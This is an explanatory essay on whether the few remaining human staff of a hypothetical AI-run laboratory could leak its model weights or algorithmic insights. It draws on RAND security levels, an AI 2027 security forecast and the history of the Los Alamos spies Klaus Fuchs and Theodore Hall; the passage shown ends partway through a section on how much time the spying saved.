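# The people an AI-run laboratory would still need, and whether they could leak its secrets

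## An AI-run laboratory and what could leak from it

An AI-run laboratory is an AI developer in which AI systems do most of the research and engineering. In each cycle of building an advanced AI model, researchers propose a change in how the model learns, engineers write the code, specialized chips in a data center carry out the training, and staff test the result and decide what to try next. In an AI-run laboratory, AI systems would do most of the proposing, coding and testing. People would still set the company's direction, repair machines, run the buildings, guard the secrets and check that the AI systems were doing what their owners wanted. These people are the remaining staff, including contractors with regular access to the buildings or computer systems.

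Today's laboratories are only partly automated. AI systems write much of the code, but people still choose the research priorities and supervise the work. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), AI systems were just beginning to automate AI research in August 2025. They do more of it now.

### Weights and insights

Such a laboratory would hold two main kinds of secret. The first is its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then run the model. A thief who copied the weights behind ChatGPT, for example, could run the same model on other machines without paying OpenAI or following its rules of use. Companies keep most weights in data centers, but *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights,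 noted that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), include methods for the main training of a model, for refining it afterwards, and for running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the kind they preferred. The method is now public. The RAND researchers point out that a rival that obtained it before publication would have gained no model to run, but could have made every language model it trained from then on more useful.

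A recipient can therefore use stolen weights at once, with no further research. A stolen insight takes longer to use, but the recipient can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. But they add that a training method is of little direct use to a recipient without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Such a recipient might still sell it to someone better equipped. The two kinds of secret also overlap, since a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make it.

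Past algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of what insights are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired a year of progress could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. This is only a loose guide to the value of one company's secrets, because the trend describes the whole field and much of that progress was public.

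The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a more recent example of insights making up for scarce hardware. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of algorithmic innovations. The comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its published cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3. Analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

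In an AI-run laboratory, weights and insights would be even harder to separate. The weights of its research systems would amount to most of its research department, and a thief who copied them and had enough chips could set the same systems to work on new insights. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about internal models, which a company uses itself and has not released. Automated research makes these models far more attractive to thieves and gives the company a reason never to release them. A rival could then no longer count on getting a public version by waiting.

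### Insiders and compartments

An insider is anyone with authorized access to a laboratory's information, systems or premises. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition that includes any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". Under that definition, a researcher who resigned last year and remembers how the training works is still an insider.

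Insiders need not be senior, or even employees. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce insider risk to authorized access and a damaging action, whether or not the person meant harm. Their human cases include Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the FBI; Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency; Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency; and Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defense contractor. Compromised employees, who pass secrets to a rival willingly or under pressure, are only some of these insiders, and many leaks don't involve them. The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also worried about employees who give information away in casual conversation or conference talks without realizing that anyone is collecting it.

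How much damage an insider can do depends partly on access. Privileged access means authorized access to a substantial share of a laboratory's most valuable recent insights. A research director would normally have it and an electrician would not, even if both work in the same building.

Compartmentalization means dividing secrets so that each person sees only what their work requires. The RAND researchers treat it as the central principle for protecting insights, and they illustrate it with a fictional company. One team there has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. With formal compartments, a researcher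 cleared for the recipe writes her a summary that answers her question but leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. A foreign intelligence service that recruited her would then get only the summary instead of the whole recipe. Under the strictest arrangement, she would not know who works on the recipe.

This protection hinders research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. It might hinder an AI-run laboratory less, since AI systems could combine the ideas while each person saw only a part. But the AI systems could also weaken the protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access to a company's code may show compartmentalized material to users who are not cleared to see it.

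### Attackers and security levels

A laboratory that can keep out a hobbyist may not be able to keep out an intelligence service. RAND's earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matches each class with a security level, which describes the protection that should stop such an attacker.

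| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Aim of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Level 1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Level 2: likely to stop most such efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far better access | Level 3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
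| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support | Level 4: likely to stop most standard operations |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Level 5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

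The wording grows more cautious toward the bottom of the table, and even level 5 does not guarantee safety. RAND put insiders in class 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate. That fits a disgruntled employee who acts alone, but an employee whom a state has bribed, blackmailed or planted combines an insider's access with the resources of class 4 or 5.

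RAND devised the levels for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to insights in 2026. A company can be at different levels for the two. For instance, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, had already separated weights from algorithmic secrets in its forecast of security at the leading American and Chinese AI projects. The separation makes sense because a company can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, but not what its staff know.

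Outsiders cannot tell exactly how well each company is protected. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with RAND's security level 2, one level below what RAND considers necessary against insiders.

The levels rest on expert judgment, not trials. For the 2026 study, RAND consulted 20 specialists, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Three had expertise in human intelligence, which means obtaining secrets through people, and one in AI research. The group rated human routes as highly feasible for attackers of every class and thought even the weakest class could exploit former employees. With so few participants, the ratings are informed opinion. However, the group included many more security engineers and managers than specialists in spying, so professional bias toward the human threat is unlikely to explain the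 high ratings.

### Why leaks matter, and what decides the danger

A technological lead lasts only as long as rivals cannot reproduce it. A laboratory whose AI systems kept improving their own successors might pull far ahead, perhaps far enough to hold a monopoly on the most capable AI. Its rivals could try to make the same discoveries, break in through computer networks, or get its secrets from people who knew them. Rivals of earlier monopolists often caught up partly through people who talked, left or spied. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of the mechanics who understood it. But Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the machines there from memory. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

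Heavy investment in a technology does not keep it secret. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter. China stole many of the plans for it, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone. The case is evidence of what a determined state can steal by any route, but it is weaker evidence about employees in particular.

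For an AI-run laboratory, the danger from its own people depends on five factors:

1. How many people remain.
2. How likely each of them is to become compromised.
3. What each of them can reach, in documents and systems or simply in conversation.
4. Whether the laboratory catches a compromised employee, and how soon.
5. What the recipient can do with the material.

Multiplying the number of employees by the chance that each is compromised gives the expected number of compromised employees. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the laboratory should expect one case among 1,000 employees and 0.1 among 100. Access, detection and the recipient's abilities then determine how much harm each case does. But the chance may not stay the same as the staff shrinks, because a rival with fewer people to choose from can put more effort into each. The people who stay may also have wider access than their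 predecessors did.

There are three main positions on the risk of leaks from an AI-run laboratory. The first is that automation will almost end leaks by staff, because a laboratory with few people can restrict and watch them closely. The second is that a single insider with the right access is enough to leak its secrets, however small the staff. The third is that stolen knowledge seldom decides a race, because the recipient still needs the equipment, engineers and practical skill to use it.

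## The case that automation will end leaks by staff

Employees can leak a laboratory's secrets because their jobs require them to know those secrets. Once AI systems do the research, most employees will no longer need to know how the newest models work, and the company can cut off their access without slowing the research much. It can isolate and constantly monitor the few people who still need the secrets. If this is right, leaks by staff are a problem for the next few years, and a fully AI-run laboratory will have almost none.

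An early version of the argument appears in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough, and that a company could vet, separate and closely monitor that many. He also pointed to trading firms. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms kept their secrets. This is hearsay, and trading firms mostly have to worry about rivals, not foreign intelligence services. Still, it suggests that a company can protect a secret even if an employee could explain it in an hour.

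Dean's security forecast is the fullest statement of the view, and adds automation, numbers and dates. It follows the AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent.

### Who has privileged access

Dean counts only employees with privileged access, meaning those who can read more than 10% of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Twenty kilobytes of plain text is about 3,300 words, or seven pages, so the threshold is about 330 words.

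Dean's standard for protecting secrets deals in similarly small amounts of data. To reach a given security level, a laboratory must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking more than 1 of the month's 10 most important kilobytes. A thief who wanted the model's weights would have to move about 2 terabytes a month. Dean says this is around a million times as much, although by his own figures it is about two billion times. A company can slow the theft of weights by limiting the data connections that leave its data centers, but this doesn't stop an employee from memorizing a page of notes.

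Because of the definition's 30-day window, the forecast doesn't count people who know only older secrets. A researcher who lost access in March would drop out of the count by May, even if she remembered everything. A company could also lower the count without dismissing anyone. If it divided the 20 kilobytes evenly among 11 separate teams, each team would hold about 9%, and nobody would have privileged access, however large the teams were. A spy in one team could still leak that team's share, but a rival that wanted all 20 kilobytes would need a spy in every team.

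### From 2,000 people to 100

Dean gives these figures for OpenBrain:

| Date | Employees with privileged access | Speed of AI research (1 = no help from AI) | Security level for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 1.3 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 25 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 |

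The number grows through 2026 because the company is still hiring and has little reason to restrict its researchers. In early 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security. By then AI systems have made research several times faster, so OpenBrain can dismiss some researchers and cut others off from the secrets. The 100 people at the end of 2027 are only those with privileged access, and the company might employ many more.

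With so few people to protect, OpenBrain can isolate them. Dean expects it to move researchers to secure sites and disconnect its systems from all outside networks (an "air gap"). An employee would then have fewer ways to send a secret out and fewer chances to meet someone who wanted it.

AI would also monitor the remaining staff. Investigators could hardly follow every trip, meeting and message of 2,000 people, but AI systems might be able to do it for 100. Dean attributes the final step to level 5 mostly to "superhuman AI surveillance and security decision making", and does not think that having fewer people would be enough without it. He thinks at least one of the 200 people with access in August would probably be compromised, and predicts that this person would lose access when the number is cut to 100.

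His table puts level 5 in December 2027, but the text puts it in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

Faster research could also make old secrets less useful. If AI systems work 25 times as fast as people did, they make about two years of ordinary progress in a month, so a spy who lost access in August would have little current information by October. But the same speed makes fresh leaks more valuable, because one month's best ideas could give a rival two years of progress. OpenBrain is in this position at level 3, well before level 5. Even if automation eventually ends the leaks, the months just before that could be the most dangerous.

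### What closing a laboratory would demand

Dean says little about daily life in a closed laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it in much more detail in their lists of what levels 4 and 5 would require for algorithmic insights.

At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who breaks into one learns nothing about the others. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Personal devices stay outside the secure areas, which have no wireless internet, and guards may search people as they leave. Staff can work remotely only from a few approved offices, need permission to travel abroad, and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews their publications and makes them take vacations, so that a substitute might notice something wrong. It also gives different people slightly different versions of a secret, so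 that if one version leaks, the company knows whom to investigate. A foreign agent might still get a job at such a laboratory, and the RAND researchers admit that finding one would be difficult. The main protection is that the agent would see only one compartment.

Level 5 goes further:

- Only people with a government security clearance, or who have passed equivalent checks, may see certain insights. RAND's version limits access to a single country's clearance system, which would exclude most foreign researchers.
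- Nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them may have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- Staff may not work on insights remotely or discuss them outside approved secure areas.
- The company restricts travel, especially to places where a foreign service might try to recruit staff, and may forbid some trips entirely.
- Staff may have to live on the site or next to it.

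These rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. RAND illustrates their effect on research with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who has a question about another team's training recipe. In an ordinary laboratory she could get the answer over lunch. At level 5 she has to send the question to administrators who are not allowed to see the technical content. Two researchers inside the other team's compartment then write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handover point on a storage device, so one question takes the time of at least four other people.

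Most of this burden comes from keeping human researchers apart, so automation should greatly reduce it. Thousands of copies of an AI system could exchange results inside a sealed data center without travel, conferences or housing. People would need to ask each other far fewer questions. Staff who accept the conditions would also be easier to find. A company that depends on 2,000 top researchers cannot risk many of them resigning because they don't want to live at work, but one that needs only 100 people can pay them extremely well and choose those willing to live there.

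Some of the drawbacks of dividing work into compartments would return, because an AI system with access to every compartment could reveal their contents to anyone free to question it. To prevent this, the company would have to confine each AI system to one compartment, which would slow the research, or strictly limit what each person could ask.

Aschenbrenner responds to the general complaint about slower research by arguing in Situational Awareness that America would do better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the benefit than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. This exaggerates the choice, since thieves rarely get everything. He is more convincing about why companies hesitate. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors, even if they would all benefit from slowing down together.

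### How much weight the forecast can bear

Dean's dates come from a scenario, and expert opinion only partly supports them. He polled security specialists twice, with 27 respondents in November 2024 and about ten in January 2025. In the first poll, 17 of the 27 agreed that no AI company would successfully protect its weights at level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed and only six agreed that the government could bring an entire frontier AI project to level 5 in less than six months, with AI security as its top defense priority and more than $100 billion to spend.

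The smaller group gave a 41.5% chance that a data center on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project, would meet level 5 standards before 2028. Dean raised the estimate because his scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement. That is reasonable within the scenario, but the experts did not independently predict his date. The question was also about a data center, and Dean thinks secrets are significantly harder to protect than weights.

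The RAND study gives another reason to expect delay. It warns that level 5 facilities need specialized construction and strict accreditation, which can take years, and that clearing staff and separating suppliers also require sustained work in advance. AI systems might speed up the planning, but they would probably speed up construction less. A company that waited until its research was automated before starting would probably spend a long time with extremely valuable secrets and only moderate protection.

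Dean's figures for China also raise doubt about how much of the improvement comes from automation. In August 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent each have 200 people with privileged access. AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast and DeepCent's only ten times as fast, yet DeepCent protects its secrets at level 4 and OpenBrain at level 3. Dean attributes this to China's more centralized project, its fear of sabotage and the lower risk of foreign spies there. So even in the forecast, a government determined to isolate researchers can do more for security than better AI does, at least for a time.

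AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since compared the scenario with events. Its first review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted rate. The speedup of AI research, on which Dean's staff cuts depend, was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

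In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace higher, at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it for coding. It would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Stretching Dean's calendar in the same way moves the 100-person stage from December 2027 to between spring 2028 and early 2029. This assumes that security work keeps pace with AI progress, which is doubtful given the long building times. The group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it.

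A delay of a year or so would barely weaken the basic argument. A bigger problem is that the events that lead OpenBrain to close itself off have not clearly begun. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* found no sign that China had merged its AI companies into a national project, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve the level 3 security rating that the scenario gave OpenBrain for 2026, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents, though they might do better on protecting model weights alone. Automation would make it easier for a company to close itself off, but the company would still need a reason. In the forecast, that reason is a major theft, followed by government help.

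The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that strong measures were necessary against the most capable attackers and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the lost productivity in a particular organization. Some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that measures such as shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most experts from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

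Automation should strengthen the case for strict security, because security would hinder research less and the secrets would be more valuable. The people who check the AI systems would benefit least. Much safety research consists of trying things on the newest model and seeing how it responds, which requires the broad access that a closed laboratory would take away. The company could restrict these people too and accept weaker checks on its AI, or let them in and have more people who know its secrets.

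## The case that one insider is enough: the physicists who spied at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, used many of the measures that Dean expects of a closed laboratory. It divided its secrets into compartments, moved its bomb designers to an isolated site and read their mail. Yet two physicists at that site, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Their spying is the main historical support for the view that one insider with the right access can leak a laboratory's secrets.

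### Half a million workers and one open laboratory

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, and the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had just over 2,500 staff at its wartime peak, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

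General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, believed in strictly compartmentalizing information. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes two basic rules: employees could have secret information only if their job required it, and then only as much as the job required. The Army split up the blueprints of its plants so that no reader could tell what a whole plant was for, and it bought raw materials from several suppliers for the same reason. A written agreement named the people at Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory who could exchange information, and listed the subjects they could not discuss.

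Groves also had agents working undercover in the project's offices and plants, and others who followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the project's official history counts more than 1,500 leaks of secret information and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In one case, agents traced sermons that mentioned uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

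Los Alamos had the tightest controls of all. Two fences separated its technical area from the outside, and guards checked badges at each gate. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail. Security officers monitored some long-distance telephone calls, and Army agents watched the nearby towns. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies.

Inside the technical area, however, the scientists could talk freely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought they would solve problems faster that way. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that he gave written secrets to anyone who could work more effectively with them, and did not regulate conversation. A weekly colloquium kept the scientists informed about the laboratory's work. Groves complained about it, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves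 still banned discussion of production schedules and engineering details from other sites.

Oppenheimer had good reason to want this freedom. The physicist Leo Szilard later told Congress that separating staff into compartments elsewhere in the project had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because people who each held half of an answer could not compare what they knew. Szilard was a fierce critic of the Army's rules and his figure is only an opinion, but many of his colleagues shared the complaint. Los Alamos ended up with a strong barrier against outsiders but very little to stop a scientist who was already inside from leaking secrets.

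### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts that the British interned him for several months during the war because he was German, then cleared him for atomic research. By the time he became a British citizen in 1942, he had volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union.

Britain sent Fuchs to New York in late 1943 with a team of scientists to work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating out the uranium that a bomb needs. In early 1944 he began meeting Harry Gold, an American chemist who carried secrets to Soviet intelligence officers. So that they would recognize each other, Fuchs was to hold a book and a tennis ball, while Gold wore gloves and carried a third glove. Nobody noticed these signals, but the historian John Earl Haynes says in the Nuclear Museum's *John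 Earl Haynes's Interview* that officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency that had taken over Fuchs, thought them absurdly conspicuous.

In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos without telling Gold, and the KGB lost contact with him for about half a year. Gold eventually found him through his sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

By then Fuchs was in the Theoretical Division, under the physicist Hans Bethe, and was working on implosion, the hardest part of the plutonium bomb. In an implosion bomb, ordinary explosives surround a plutonium core and squeeze it from all sides until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Fuchs wrote several reports for the laboratory, some with Bethe. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), nobody there understood the implosion bomb better than he did, since he had done much of the work on it.

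Gold later told the FBI that Fuchs had given him information five times: twice in New York in 1944, once in Cambridge in early 1945, and twice in Santa Fe, in June and September 1945. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the first transfer of Los Alamos secrets to June 1945, but this is probably too late. *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics* (Dombey, 2010) quotes a cable of 10 April 1945 in which Moscow already called Fuchs's information on the bomb "of great value". That information covered the amount of nuclear explosive, the implosion method, and electromagnetic separation, a way of enriching uranium that the project used at Oak Ridge, so Fuchs was passing on more than his own work. He later gave Gold sketches of the plutonium bomb with its dimensions.

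Fuchs also knew about early work on the hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic bomb sets off nuclear fusion. In 1946 he attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on a design called the Super. He and the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a secret patent on a way to ignite the Super. Fuchs returned to Britain that year and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center. He gave the ignition scheme to the Soviets in 1948.

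The Super would not have worked. Later calculations showed that it needed a few kilograms of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, when the United States was making only tens of grams a year. But Soviet scientists used what Fuchs gave them to argue for a full hydrogen bomb program. Even a failed design can show a rival which problems the leader considers worth the effort, and an AI company's research plans might be useful in the same way.

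Fuchs spied out of conviction. In his confession, he described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his work as a spy. The friends he made at Los Alamos suspected nothing. He called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb "the worst I have done", in a part of the confession reproduced in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. At Harwell he began to have doubts and held some information back, but he did not stop until early 1949.

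### Theodore Hall

Hall was much less important to the project. He had graduated from Harvard at 18, and at 19 he was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he ran experiments for the implosion bomb. But he was a scientist, not a technician, so the rules allowed him into the colloquium.

In October 1944, on leave in New York, Hall went looking for Soviet intelligence and offered his help. According to a Soviet cable from November, he handed over a report on Los Alamos and named the project's leading people. His first courier was Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard. The two arranged meetings through coded references to *Leaves of Grass*, Walt Whitman's book of poems. In December Hall delivered an update on the plutonium bomb, which was probably the first atomic secret to leave Los Alamos, according to Smithsonian magazine.

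Hall knew about more than his own experiments. Dombey notes that Hall had listed eight of the project's sites in a May 1945 cable. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*, he also passed on several methods of purifying plutonium.

Lona Cohen, an American communist, collected more papers from Hall in Albuquerque in August 1945, soon after the bombs fell on Japan. Agents were searching train passengers when she reached the station. She hid his sketch and documents in a box of tissues and pretended to have lost her ticket. In the confusion the police handed the box back to her without looking under the tissues.

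Half a century later, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian magazine, Hall wrote that he had considered an American monopoly on the bomb dangerous and had wanted to prevent it. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy*, is skeptical, because a balance of power was an easier motive to claim in the 1990s than in 1944. Hall had been a young communist, and he later seemed to accept that arrogance had played a part. There is little evidence from the time to settle the matter. If he was telling the truth, fear of what one country might do with the bomb was reason enough for him to help the Soviet Union, whether or not he felt loyal to it. Some employees of an AI-run laboratory might feel the same fear about a company about to gain a monopoly on the most capable AI.

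### Why nobody caught them

Wellerstein points out that the project's security force did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, despite its checks on mail, telephones and travel. Security did better elsewhere. At the Chicago laboratory, the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting a known Soviet intelligence officer, and the Army posted him to rural Canada. At Berkeley, the physicist Joseph Weinberg lost his place in the project after he offered his help to a local Communist Party organizer whose house the FBI had bugged. Army and FBI agents separately followed another Berkeley scientist, Martin Kamen, to a lunch with a Soviet diplomat in San Francisco. The project dismissed him, although he may have discussed only nuclear medicine.

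In all three cases, investigators were already watching one of the people at the meeting. Fuchs and Hall met couriers instead. Fuchs's courier, Gold, was a quiet chemist from Philadelphia with no visible connection to the bomb, and he could meet Fuchs in Santa Fe and a Soviet officer in New York without bringing the two together.

American investigators were also looking mainly for German spies. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviet Union, then an ally, ranked fourth among their targets, after Germany, Japan and Italy. So the record at Los Alamos shows that extensive surveillance failed when investigators focused on the wrong countries and the spies used intermediaries, not that surveillance of staff cannot work.

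The Soviets could not always identify their own sources either. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944 and hurried away. Soviet intelligence tried to find and recruit him but never learned who he was.

### How decrypted cables exposed them

The evidence that exposed both men came from Soviet cables. Soviet officers in the United States sent them to Moscow in code during the war, and the Americans kept copies. Army codebreakers gradually learned to read some of them in a project called Venona. The cables usually referred to sources by code name, so investigators had to identify the sources from details of their lives.

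One Soviet source had the code name REST, which was changed to CHARLES in October 1944. Few scientists knew enough to be this source, and investigators considered both Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, the senior British theorist at Los Alamos. According to Dombey, they settled on Fuchs because of two cables. One, from June 1944, referred to a report from REST numbered MSN-12, which Fuchs had written. The other, from November 1944, mentioned that CHARLES had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had visited the Chicago laboratory late that year, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos.

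By September 1949 investigators were sure the spy was Fuchs, but they needed a confession, because using the cables in court would reveal that they had broken the code. William Skardon, an interrogator for MI5, the British security service, questioned Fuchs several times. Fuchs denied everything at first, then confessed in January 1950. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to 14 years in prison and served nine.

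Fuchs's description of his courier helped the FBI find Gold, who confessed after agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. Gold led them to another of his contacts, the Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass. But he could not lead them to Hall, who had used different couriers.

The cables identified Hall more directly than Fuchs, because one of them gave his full name. But when the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, he admitted nothing, and the government preferred to keep Venona secret rather than put him on trial. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, and he died in 1999 without being charged.

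The investigation flagged Peierls, who was innocent. He was German by birth, had a Russian wife and knew many of the same secrets as Fuchs. British officials intercepted his mail and tapped his telephone. They found no substantial reason to doubt his loyalty and closed his file in 1953, but four years later the United States still would not let Britain show him American secrets.

Investigators discovered the spying far too late to protect the bomb's design. They identified Fuchs about four years after his last meeting with Gold in Santa Fe, and a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That bomb had almost the same design as the one the Americans had tested in 1945.

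### From Los Alamos to an AI-run laboratory

Historians know of four wartime spies at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whom they confirmed only in 2019. That is about one for every 600 people employed there at the peak. This is a fairer comparison than the one often made with the project's half a million workers, most of whom had nothing decisive to leak. There may have been more spies, since several code names in the cables still have no known owner.

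The figure also reflects its time. Many scientists of that generation had communist friends or had been party members, and helping an ally must have seemed less like treason than helping an enemy. The Department of Energy thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of the project altogether.

Dean forecasts that 2,000 people at OpenBrain will have privileged access in December 2026, and Los Alamos was close to that size. Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that isolating a few thousand experts is not enough to prevent leaks, but weaker evidence about the 100 people he expects to remain a year later.

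The Soviets also didn't rely on one insider. Haynes stresses that a lone source may exaggerate or secretly work for the other side. At Los Alamos the KGB could compare reports from a senior physicist, a junior one and a machinist, none of whom knew about the others. Fuchs supplied the most useful information, but Hall's reports helped confirm it. An AI-run laboratory with very few people might leave a rival with only one source. That would matter less for AI than for a bomb, because the rival could often check a stolen training method by trying it on a small model.

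An insider like Fuchs is harder for a laboratory to guard against. He had access because he was good at the work and the project needed him. If it had removed everyone with a doubtful past, the project would have lost some of its best people, including Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had been communists. An Army investigator suggested replacing Oppenheimer as one option, but Groves considered him essential and cleared him. As far as Haynes knows, Oppenheimer rejected every Soviet approach. But the project's willingness to trust talented people like him also left it open to Fuchs.

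The main weakness of the comparison is that people did all the thinking at Los Alamos. The theorists could not design the bomb without understanding how its parts worked together, so Oppenheimer had to let them share what they knew. Fuchs could explain implosion because he had helped to work it out. In an AI-run laboratory, AI systems could do the thinking while the remaining staff saw only summaries. A manager might know that a new training method had halved the cost of a model, but be unable to explain how.

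A rival might also have less time to use what its source knows. The KGB lost touch with Fuchs for about half a year, and what he knew was still valuable when Gold found him. At the research speeds in Dean's forecast, his knowledge would have gone out of date much sooner.

But insiders can also pass on documents, which requires access more than understanding. Lona Cohen did not have to understand the sketch in her tissue box to smuggle it out of New Mexico. A manager who could not explain a training method might still be able to copy the file that described it.

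## The case that stolen knowledge seldom decides a race

By late 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but it still needed almost four years to build a copy. People who think leaks seldom decide a race emphasize that delay. They argue that a rival's speed depends mostly on its materials, factories and skilled people, which a spy cannot hand over. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory could keep most of its lead even after many of its secrets leaked.

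### How much time the spies saved

The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project one to two years. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, says it saved a year or two. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, the standard history of the project, believes the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

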